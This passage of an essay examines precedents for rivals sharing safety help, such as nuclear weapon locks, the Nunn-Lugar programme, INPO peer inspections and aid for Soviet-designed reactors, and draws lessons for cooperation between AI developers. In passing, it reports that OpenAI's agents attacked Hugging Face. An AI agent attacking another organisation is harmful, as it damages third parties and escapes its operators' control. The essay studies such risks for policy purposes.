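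The loss to the safety of Chinese weapons may have been smaller. China claimed to have used insensitive explosives successfully in a test in July 1996, before joint projects with the Americans had begun. However, the tests of those years also helped China design lighter and smaller warheads. China conducted a test for a new generation of warheads during a week-long visit by Hecker's team in October 1994, and the hosts did not mention the test.

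Meanwhile, Russia's weapons laboratories continued to work with China's. Hecker concludes from open Russian sources that they concentrated on science relevant to weapons and paid less attention to safety and security. American withdrawal therefore left China with a partner less interested in the subjects the United States cared about most.

### What China wanted from the exchanges

China's weapons academy had about 20,000 employees in 2004, of whom only about 100 worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks. Its senior adviser, Hu Side, told Hecker that the academy was much more interested in basic science, which cooperation would help it improve at lower cost. The exchanges, which the Americans valued mainly for safety, thus appealed to the Chinese mainly because they could also improve China's capabilities.

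Hecker thinks China was less interested in the details of American weapons than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models. China has since rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern scientific laboratory, apparently on the American pattern. Most of this knowledge probably came from universities and from Chinese scientists who had worked abroad, since the official exchanges were short and narrow. But China's interest in these methods raises a problem for Ding's argument as a guide to policy. Scientists who work together closely enough to pass on a complex safety technique will also pass on research habits that make the recipient more capable, and no one can filter those habits out of their conversations.

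### Trust, political cost or fear of leaks

Ding compares the argument about trust with two other explanations. One is that leaders refuse to help when it would hurt them politically at home or with allies. The other is proliferation risk, the danger that the help will improve the recipient's weapons or spread weapons knowledge further.

Political risk explains the Soviet and Pakistani cases poorly. The United States described the locks to the Soviet Union, its main enemy, soon after a crisis that nearly led to war, but withheld them from Pakistan, a partner against terrorism that was receiving other nuclear security aid. Political risk explains the end of the Chinese exchanges much better. Scientists on both sides wanted to resume them, but American officials did not dare to sign the statement needed to do so.

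Proliferation risk fits more of the cases. The idea of a lock alone revealed almost nothing about American weapons. Russia had inherited the experience of 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 for the United States, so its scientists had relatively little to learn. China had carried out about 45, and Hecker accepts that it would have learned more than the Russians did. According to the report that Lewis quotes, the Clinton administration did not share the locks with China because it feared giving away too much. France fits less well because it was well behind and still received help, but Nixon wanted French forces to become stronger.

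The timing doesn't fit the argument about trust well. American scientists had been meeting people from China's weapons programme for more than a decade before Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, yet cooperation with Russia soon went much further. After the Soviet collapse, officials in Washington feared what might happen to Russian weapons, and they gave the scientists room to work. Trust between scientists is probably necessary for sharing a complex system, but governments decide whether scientists may act on that trust. Nobody can cleanly separate the explanations, because there are so few cases and the least trusted countries also have the most to learn.

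RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI. It recommends building relationships between experts now, because later cooperation may depend on them. It also warns that technical help could advance Chinese AI, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects. That suggestion is in tension with the advice to build relationships, because protocols can be shared by disclosing them. Working on them may therefore do little to create the close relationships needed to share a complex technique.

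### Objections to sharing a lock

A safer weapon is easier to deploy, and American policy provides some evidence of this. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe because he worried that the weapons were not secure. The halt ended once plans for the locks were under way. The locks made each weapon safer but also removed a reason not to send more, which is an example of risk compensation. However, the locks also made the many weapons already in Europe safer.

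The worry is more serious for Pakistan. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007) reports that the country is thought to store its warheads in pieces, with the nuclear core apart from the explosives and both away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Storing them this way protects against theft and unauthorised use even without a lock. A lock might persuade Pakistan's generals that they could safely keep weapons assembled. But they would probably assemble the weapons in a crisis anyway, which is when a lock would be most valuable. A donor could offer the lock on condition that Pakistan keeps its weapons in pieces in peacetime, but the donor would struggle to check that it did.

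Help can also look like acceptance of the recipient's arsenal. American officials worried that aid to France would lead other allies to ask for the same and would cast doubt on American support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is one reason they kept it secret. This objection is strongest before a country has built a bomb, when a promise of help would make building one more attractive, and weaker afterwards. Pakistan had about 60 warheads by 2007, and withholding the locks did not reduce that number. Secret aid sends a weaker signal, but only while it stays secret. When the French programme became public, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the White House had to deny breaking the law. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) noted that the French government had to insist that its forces did not depend on foreign technology.

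The recipient may not trust the lock. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. The donor's assurance cannot settle this, because a donor that had hidden a switch would give the same assurance. A recipient that builds the lock itself has much less to fear, which is a reason to share principles rather than finished devices. Lewis mentions a colleague who argued in 1999 for declassifying basic information about the locks for countries such as Pakistan. The same approach could work between AI developers, since a company is more likely to use a rival's monitoring tool if it can read the code and rebuild it. But a recipient that builds its own version may make mistakes that the donor has already learned to avoid, and correcting them takes the close cooperation that rivals find hardest.

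## The Nunn-Lugar programme to secure Soviet weapons

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States paid to guard or destroy much of its former rival's arsenal through the Nunn-Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction. This was far more expensive than describing a lock to a rival, and it is the largest case of one power paying to make another's weapons safer.

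### What the Soviet Union left behind

The Soviet collapse left about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Russia also inherited about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The collapse left an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American government programmes for Congress.

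The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material by watching workers closely and punishing them severely. It never kept a complete inventory (Woolf, 2002, *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*). Once the police state weakened, an underpaid worker might steal uranium without anyone noticing it was missing.

A thief needs only one badly guarded building. A bomb takes as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so 1% of the 600 tonnes could make about 240 bombs. This was another weaker-link problem, so improving security at any building helped. A stolen bomb could have killed people anywhere, so the United States had its own reasons to pay. Theft was a real danger, though the known cases were small. In January 2007, news media reported that Georgia had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium.

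### Paying for tasks instead of handing over money

In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing Soviet weapons. An agreement with Russia in June 1992 set the legal terms. Further agreements listed the equipment, services and training the United States would provide for each kind of work, and how much it would spend.

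Russia mostly received goods and services instead of money. The Pentagon hired contractors, many of them American, to supply equipment, build facilities and dismantle missiles. It could check how Russia used the equipment, though the agreement on missiles required 30 days' notice and allowed only three inspections a year. Congress banned spending on some things Russia might have wanted, including housing for retired officers and the conversion of arms factories to civilian work.

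The Department of Energy ran a separate programme for nuclear material, which supplied fences, cameras, tamper-proof seals and computerised inventories. Other programmes paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so they would not sell their knowledge abroad. More than 22,000 former weapons scientists received civilian work. According to a 1999 audit of one such programme, cited by Woolf, Russian institutes had received only about a third of the funds, and taxes and fees then reduced what reached the scientists.

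Congress gave the Pentagon's programme $300 million to $400 million a year until 1998 and $403 million to $475 million a year from 1999 to 2002. In 2012 it gave $508 million, about half of what all American agencies spent on such work in the former Soviet states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

The Pentagon kept a running count of the programme's results. The 1994 stock and the final totals below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), and the 2012 totals come from the agency's scorecard for that year. The earlier totals come from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Bellona (2008) and Lugar's web page, *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*.

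| Total by | Warheads deactivated | Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | Submarine missiles eliminated | Missile submarines destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | 6,760 | 587 | 549 | 28 |
| October 2008 | 7,298 | 724 | 631 | 31 |
| Late 2010 | 7,599 | 791 | 651 | 32 |
| June 2012 | 7,619 | 902 | 680 | 33 |
| May 2013 | 7,616 | 926 | 695 | 33 |
| *Stock around 1994* | *13,300* | *1,473* | *936* | *48* |

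The programme did most of its work on warheads early. *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004* (Lugar, 2005) reports 312 deactivations that year, but the programme deactivated only about 20 warheads between late 2010 and mid-2012. The small drop in the last year is presumably a correction.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all their nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that promises of American assistance helped persuade them. Their disarmament was probably the programme's greatest success, because it left one government in charge of the arsenal instead of four. The programme's effect in Russia is harder to judge, because Russia had already agreed to cut its forces under an arms treaty. American money may have sped up those cuts more than it caused them.

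### Buildings that were only partly secure

The Pentagon's count of weapons removed from service closely measures what the United States wanted to achieve. Security is harder to measure because the aim was to keep material safe for decades, but officials could count only the equipment they had installed.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the Department of Energy had spent $1.3 billion and reported that it had "secured" 175 of a planned 210 buildings. But it counted a building as secured once workers had made quick improvements, such as bricking up windows and fitting stronger doors. At 51 of the 175, a fuller set of improvements was still unfinished. Officials considered theft by employees the greatest threat, and most of the protection against it, such as computerised inventories, was among these later improvements.

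The 175 buildings held about 300 tonnes of material, half of the estimated total. Hundreds of tonnes more were at two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, and Russia refused all help there. American officials had shown senior Russians around the equivalent plant in Texas but got no visit in return. The two Russian sites may have been better guarded than the rest, but the United States could not find out. A donor may never reach the weakest site if the recipient chooses which sites to open.

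The work to secure warhead storage sites went better. By September 2006 the two departments had improved security at 62 of the 97 sites they planned to upgrade, and they finished the rest by about 2009.

Upkeep was a problem from the start. At one site, the Department of Energy completed its improvements in 1998 and then lost access from 1999 to 2002. It had made no specific plan for maintaining the equipment, and when its staff returned, they found it in severe disrepair. Repairs cost about $800,000. GAO's auditors later visited four civilian institutes, and officials at three of them worried about paying for maintenance once American support ended. Some equipment also lacked legally required Russian certification, so the Russian government might refuse to maintain it.

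The department responded by rating each site on seven aspects of upkeep, including training, spare parts and a maintenance budget. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compares the ratings for 25 sites in GAO's 2010 audit with their final ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, though many sites still had some low scores. Teaching people to run a security system seems to have worked, but it took many more years than installing one.

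### The rocket-fuel plant that had no fuel

Workers have to drain a liquid-fuelled missile before they can cut it up. By the mid-1990s, Russia's storage tanks were full of heptyl, a toxic rocket fuel, and the lack of space threatened to delay the destruction of missiles. Russia asked the United States to help it dispose of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, along with the chemicals that make it burn.

The Pentagon first offered mobile incinerators, but in 1994 it decided to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn the fuel into commercial chemicals. It hired the American company Thiokol the next year. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) reports that Russia expected the plant to open by the end of 1997, but it was not ready until 2002. In the meantime, Russia had stopped making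 new heptyl and was using the old missile fuel to launch satellites. From 1995 to June 2002 it launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which burned about 12,500 tonnes, and engine tests may have used a similar amount.

American officials learned of this only in early 2002, a few months before the plant was to start work. By then the tanks were almost empty. By July the Pentagon had spent $95.5 million on the fuel plant and on designing a second one for the other chemicals. It was also paying $197,000 a month to maintain and guard a plant with nothing to process. GAO later counted the project as one of two failures in Russia that together cost almost $200 million.

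The agreement did not oblige Russia to deliver any fuel. It specified what the United States would supply, while Russia had to provide little more than technical requirements. It also set no penalty if Russia left the plant unused.

The Pentagon had no right to measure the fuel in the tanks and had never asked for that right. It inspected the containers it had provided for transporting fuel, but the inspectors mostly checked serial numbers and relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. These inspections stopped in June 1999 because the two sides had not agreed on new procedures.

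The Pentagon had also made its agreement with the wrong part of the Russian government. By 2002 its partner was the space agency, but the fuel belonged to the Ministry of Defence, which was selling it to a rocket manufacturer. The space agency's manager for the plant said he learned of the sales only in December 2001. The ministry had kept asking when the plant would be ready, so he assumed it still needed one. The inspector general did not ask the ministry for its account.

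In December 1992 Russian officials had told the Pentagon that they planned to use some of the fuel for space launches, although they expected this to take only 3,000 tonnes. Even so, the Pentagon's project plans never listed other uses of the fuel as a risk.

Requiring Russia to deliver the fuel would have protected the investment, but might have forced Russia to destroy something useful. A right to check the tanks would have been more valuable, because the Pentagon could have stopped building once the fuel began to run out. The failure wasted money more than it harmed safety, since the tanks were empty and Russia could go on dismantling missiles. Afterwards, Russian agencies agreed to binding commitments and regular joint reviews, and the Pentagon gained the right to audit money Russia earned from American help.

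### Did the help pay for new weapons?

Some members of Congress objected that the programme subsidised Russia's armed forces. If the United States pays to scrap an old submarine, Russia can spend the money it saves on a new one. The problem remains even if the United States gives help in kind, as in the earlier example of two countries building dikes.

But help frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the work. The objection therefore depends on what Russia would have spent on that work without the programme, which nobody can observe directly.

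The rocket fuel provides the best evidence for the objection. The Pentagon spent at least $41.7 million moving and storing fuel, some of which Russia then sold. A Russian space official told the Pentagon by telephone that some of the reprocessed fuel had gone to missile development tests. Russia already owned the fuel, but American help in collecting it probably saved it some money. The objection also applies to missile dismantling in general, since Russia had promised by treaty to do that work.

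The argument that American aid freed Russian money for other uses is weaker for the security of nuclear material. The site that fell into disrepair after 1999 was not paying to maintain equipment it already had, so it probably would not have bought the equipment itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the programme began, Russia lacked the money and political will to secure its weapons and material alone. That had changed by September 2006, when a senior official at Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, said that Russia no longer needed American help. Later aid is therefore more likely to have freed Russian money than aid in the 1990s was.

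William Perry, a former defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means". It cost about $430 million a year on average over its first 11 years, when the United States was spending roughly $8 billion a year to maintain and operate its own long-range nuclear forces. Even if some of the aid freed money for Russian weapons, the programme was probably a good bargain for the United States. Some in Congress wanted to make the aid depend on wider changes in Russian policy. Their opponents replied that Russia would refuse the money, keep its weapons and continue the same policies.

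Aid frees the least money for other uses when it pays for something the recipient would not have bought, but a recipient that would not have bought a safeguard may not maintain it either. An AI developer that donates safety testing to a rival would face the same difficulty. If the rival would have done the tests anyway, it can use the computing power it saves to build more capable models. If it would not have done them, it may stop testing when the donations end.

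### Why Russia ended the programme

The 1992 agreement was due to expire in June 2013, and in 2012 the United States proposed to extend it with few changes. Russia refused that October, saying the programme was "not consistent with our ideas" about how the two countries should cooperate. Russia could now afford much of the work and disliked giving American contractors access to military sites. Its officials also thought it unfair that Americans could inspect Russian facilities when Russians had no similar rights in the United States. But the Pentagon's contracting rules required it to check how recipients used its equipment, so it could not simply drop its demands for access.

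A narrower agreement in June 2013 let work on nuclear material continue but excluded the Russian Ministry of Defence, so American help with missiles and warheads ended. Russia ended nearly all the remaining cooperation in December 2014, after it invaded Ukraine and the United States imposed sanctions. Congress also largely banned new spending on nuclear security in Russia, starting in fiscal year 2015. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by 2020.

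The political quarrel was the immediate cause of the final break, but the programme was already shrinking because Russia no longer needed the money. Helping a weak link may work best for only the few years when the recipient is too poor to do without it. The Department of Energy had expected to support Russian sites until 2018. When Russia ended cooperation, the department had agreed on a $1 million project to move one site's guards closer to the material, but Russia had not yet signed the contract.

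The destruction of missiles and submarines is a lasting gain, though Russia can build new ones. The state of the security systems is less certain. Experts told GAO in 2020 that Russian sites had probably maintained their defences against outsiders but were probably not doing enough to prevent theft by employees. They could not be sure, because few Americans had visited the sites since 2014. Some of the training and rules survived. American experts kept helping Russia's civilian nuclear regulator after the break and contributed to 11 regulations, but nobody outside Russia knows how well the sites follow them.

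### What AI developers may lack

Russia accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive sites because it badly needed money. Few leading AI developers need money that badly. OpenAI could easily have paid to monitor the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rival's offer to pay would have given it little reason to open its laboratories. A developer that does need money is more likely to be struggling, and helping it stay in the race may add to the danger.

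The programme could also count much of what it achieved, such as dismantled submarines, because the results were lasting and visible to inspectors. AI safety is more like the security of nuclear material, because monitoring protects people only while staff keep it running and respond to its alarms. A donor that counted how many of a rival's systems have monitors could be misled, as Congress was by the count of "secured" buildings. The donor would learn more from unannounced checks of the share of alerts that staff investigate.

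Finally, the United States government was not competing with Russia for customers. It paid from its defence budget, and no American company lost sales when Russia scrapped a missile. The rocket fuel was an exception. While the Pentagon was planning to destroy it, other American officials were negotiating Russia's entry into the commercial launch market. Their 1993 agreement limited the number of satellites Russia could launch and required it to charge prices comparable to its competitors'. American aid then helped collect fuel for a business that competed with American companies. An AI developer that helps a rival always faces this conflict, which is a reason for governments or foundations to pay for such help instead.

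## Inspection and aid among nuclear power operators

Since the early 1980s, the American companies that run nuclear power plants have inspected one another's plants, graded them in private and sent staff to help the worst. They began after March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied this system as a possible model for oil companies. It found that the reaction to the accident had kept the nuclear industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades, which also hurt companies that had no part in the accident.

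Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies saw badly run plants elsewhere as a threat to their own survival. A well-run plant's permission to keep operating depended on the weakest member, even though its physical safety did not. The law also makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this liability is what pushed the companies to act.

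### Peer visits, private grades and insurance

In April and May 1979, several heads of electric utilities concluded that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, as they later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. That autumn a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

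The oil spill commission describes how INPO worked around 2010, when it covered 66 sites with 104 reactors. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for a single visit and could not come from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks at the site and one or two more on its report. Each plant had an inspection every two years. The visiting peers took home what they had seen, so inspections also spread tacit knowledge. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

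Once a year INPO's president met the 26 chief executives alone and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner with the wider industry, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Chief executives who learned that another company was taking too much risk could help this weak link by lending it staff.

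The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers plant damage and lost power, also charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and none ever left. The founders had planned to link INPO to insurance from the start. Mattson, an NRC official who met them in August 1979, reported that they expected to make INPO membership a condition of a new mutual insurance plan (Mattson 1979).

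INPO has no legal power, which limited what it could do about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on duty. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The reactors stopped only when the regulator, the NRC, ordered them to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting them, and this pressure from peers led to several top executives losing their jobs.

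### How much credit INPO deserves

After the 1980s, nuclear plants ran more efficiently and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their earlier level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

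INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for the improvement in safety, but nobody can say how much. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

Safety also helped operators' profits. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or slightly under $1 million a reactor. Preventing one shutdown would pay for roughly ten years of a reactor's share, ignoring inflation. Peer inspection may work less well for precautions that don't save operators money.

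Inspections that focus on management can miss faulty equipment. In the summer of 1984 an NRC team examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the plant later lost its feedwater system through a series of equipment failures and operator errors. The NRC then switched to examining individual safety systems in depth. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that INPO's evaluations were similar to the NRC's earlier management inspections, though more thorough.

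Another drawback is that the reports are secret. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make plant staff less candid and lead utilities to aim for the legal minimum. That is plausible, since people hide mistakes from anyone who might punish them in public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questions whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

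A public regulator can be tempted to inspect less when a private body inspects well. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

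However, many of the newest companies have not joined. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Some others said they might join later, and one argued that INPO's methods, which were developed for large reactors, need adapting to small ones. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was talking to another five. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that INPO wants to help new entrants build and run their plants safely. But a start-up with no plant in operation has much less to lose than a utility with ten, so fear of a shared disaster gives it less reason to join.

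### What Fukushima revealed about peer review abroad

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed operators outside the United States that they too could be harmed by an accident at another operator's plant. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends international teams to review members' plants. Until 2011 its reviews covered how staff ran a plant but not whether the plant's design was good enough. WANO also had no single regulator or insurer to enforce its advice, since its members answer to many different governments, so it could not compel a plant to change.

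In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The next month WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said that the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to how staff ran reactors, but not to reactor design. Safety reviews often assumed that only one reactor at a site would have an accident, but the tsunami disabled several at Fukushima. Visiting operators are good at spotting habits worse than their own, but they are likely to miss a danger that the whole profession has overlooked.

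That October, about 600 participants at WANO's general meeting in China pledged support for reforms, as World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reports. Kearney's *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011), which republishes a trade report, lists the main ones. Reviews would cover design upgrades and happen every four years, with follow-up visits in between. Members that did not comply would face sanctions, and WANO would need nearly three times as many staff. WANO later announced that it had completed the 12 projects it set itself after the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements*.

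The accident also hurt operators far from Japan. Camacho notes that it stopped an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and prompted Germany to close all its reactors. German operators had as much reason as American utilities to care about the height of a rival's sea wall, but they had no way to make anyone raise it.

### Western money for Soviet-designed reactors

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments faced weak links that peer pressure could not fix. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994) counted 58 Soviet-designed power reactors in the region, 25 of which Western experts considered too dangerous to run and too expensive to bring up to standard. Most of these 25 were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and the rest were VVER-440/230s, an early pressurised-water design. Neither type has a containment structure to keep radioactive material inside after an accident.

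In 1992 the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to quickly make Soviet-designed reactors safer and to have the worst ones closed as soon as practicable. By late 1999 donors had committed about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000). The European Union gave the most, and the United States gave about $545 million. The Department of Energy spent $4 million of the American money on a two-year INPO membership so that it could use the institute's documents and procedures at the Soviet-designed plants.

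In 1993 the G7 had the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) set up the Nuclear Safety Account, which pooled donors' money for urgent improvements and was their main tool for tying money to plant closures. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (1994) made any equipment for the most dangerous plants conditional on a plan to close them early. The table shows the terms GAO reported in 2000 and what happened afterwards. The money for Chernobyl was a wider G7 package of loans and grants.

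| Reactors | Money | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | $28 million | Close by 1998 if replacement power is available | Two closed by 2003 and two in 2006 |
| Ignalina 1–2, Lithuania | $38 million | Unit 1 stops by mid-1998 unless it gets a new licence | Got the licence; closed in 2004 and 2009 |
| Leningrad 1–4, Russia | $32 million | Safety studies and operating permits; no closing date | Units 1 and 2 closed in 2018 and 2020 |
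| Kola 1–2, Russia | $23 million | Safety study and annual permits; no closing date | Still running in 2000 |
| Novovoronezh 3–4, Russia | $24 million | Safety studies and annual permits; no firm closing date | Still running in 2000 |
| Chernobyl 3, Ukraine | Over $2 billion | Close by 2000 | Closed in December 2000 |

The closure terms for Bulgaria and Lithuania had gaps that let the reactors keep running. Bulgaria did not develop replacement power, and Lithuania's own safety authority granted the new licence. An EBRD official told GAO that the grants were too small to decide whether a country closed a reactor. In 1993 the World Bank and other institutions had estimated that replacing all the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion.

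European Union membership was a much stronger lever. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia wanted to join, and the Union made closing their most dangerous reactors a condition. Slovakia agreed to close its two at Bohunice with no money linked to the promise at the time. Closure was still expensive. The EBRD reports that a fund for dismantling Kozloduy 1–4 and helping Bulgaria's energy sector adjust had received over €1.2 billion by the end of 2023. That is about forty times the original safety grant. Donors had no comparable lever with Russia, which was not seeking membership.

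Fear of lawsuits also slowed the aid. American contractors worried that victims would sue them if a reactor they had worked on later had an accident. GAO found in 1994 that many engineering firms were refusing work until they had legal protection. A developer that installs its safety tools in a rival's models may have the same worry.

### Did the upgrades keep dangerous reactors running?

Safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told GAO that the aid had encouraged operators to keep running flawed reactors. The best evidence was a May 1999 letter in which Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping modernise Russian plants, including the most dangerous ones. Countries also used new risk studies to argue that their reactors were now safe, although American specialists warned that the results were uncertain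 and easy to manipulate.

Leningrad 1, the first large RBMK, started up in 1973 with a design life of 30 years and ran for 45, closing in December 2018. The Moscow Times' *EBRD offers safety loan* lists units 1 and 2 as the Leningrad units that would receive EBRD money. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a large modernisation programme later extended the life of all four units by 15 years.

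A reactor's total risk is roughly its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years it keeps running. In 1995, when Russia agreed terms with the EBRD, Leningrad 1 had eight years of its design life left, but it ran for 23 more years, until 2018. If the upgrades caused the whole extension, they had to cut the yearly risk by about 65% to keep the total risk from rising. If Russia would have run the reactor that long anyway, any cut in the yearly risk lowered the total.

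The second assumption is probably closer to the truth. Russia never accepted that the reactors had to close, and many experts told GAO that countries would run them for as long as it paid. The grants were too small to buy closure and probably too small to cause a 15-year extension. The EBRD granted $32 million for Leningrad, while the IAEA's head of nuclear safety estimated that significant improvements to the RBMKs would cost $50 million to $100 million a plant. But grants that small may not have made the reactors much safer either. In 1994 an American official thought the equipment had not yet improved enough to reduce the risk of an accident.

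Donors tried to pick improvements that would not prolong a reactor's life. Fire doors, alarms and operator training make daily operation safer without replacing worn-out parts. In June 1999 the Department of Energy refused to replace a steam valve at a VVER-440/230 plant because the new part might have kept the plant running longer. The drawback of this rule is that the reactor may run anyway with the old valve. The rule also left cheap work undone. Ukrainian plants still needed about 2,000 fire doors, and the local manufacturer had stopped making them because the plants could not pay.

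The dispute arose again years later in Ukraine. Bankwatch, a group that campaigns on development banks' lending, objected that EBRD money for safety upgrades would help keep 12 reactors running at least ten years past their planned closing dates. One of them had already stopped and would restart. The aid was more directly linked to longer operation in Ukraine than at Leningrad.

As in the models of AI races, even a modest improvement is worth making if the recipient would keep operating anyway, but it can do harm if the recipient is about to stop because operating has become too dangerous or expensive.

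### Civil nuclear help and weapons programmes

Help with a peaceful activity can also make a more dangerous one possible. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that help with civil nuclear power has spread nuclear weapons, because power and weapons programmes need similar materials, equipment and engineers. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as wealth and rivalry with neighbours, he found that countries that had received more help were more likely to seek or build nuclear weapons, especially when they also faced military threats. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

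A country that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil nuclear help, so the help may reflect its plans rather than cause them. Signed agreements are a rough measure of that help, since some led to reactors and others to very little. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, puts more weight on sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a power programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

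These findings conflict less than they seem to. General help gives a country more options, while inspections and the fear of losing foreign supplies discourage it from using those options to build weapons. Fuhrmann's result is also weak evidence against the reactor safety grants, because the recipients already had reactors and Russia already had nuclear weapons. It is more relevant to AI developers that send a rival their engineers or teach it general methods, because the rival may use those skills only for safety at first, then use them to improve capabilities as competition intensifies.

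### Which of these conditions AI developers share

INPO worked because companies shared a reputation, a regulator could act on what inspectors found, and the secrets that inspectors saw had little commercial value. AI developers share a reputation only in part. A major AI disaster might turn governments against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other developers carried on as usual. Smaller accidents may even send customers to a careful rival, who then has less reason to help.

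No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. Offshore oil drilling suggests that regulation could matter a great deal. From 2004 to 2009 the industry had more than four times as many deaths per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The oil spill commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation. It also warned against letting an industry's lobbying group set safety standards. Standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies, had come to reflect what almost every company could already do. The standards body that American AI companies are planning runs the same risk.

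AI developers differ most from nuclear operators in how much an inspection could reveal to a competitor. American reactors used a small number of known designs, and a utility lost few customers if another utility learned how it trained its staff. Oil companies worried more about exposing their technology, and about breaking competition law by working together. AI developers have even more to protect, because a visitor who watches a company train its models could learn its most valuable methods. AI developers could use permanent inspectors whose contracts bar them from working for a rival, instead of borrowing engineers from competitors. These inspectors would still find weaknesses, but engineers would no longer bring good practices back to their own companies.

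## Alignment methods that were published and adopted by rivals

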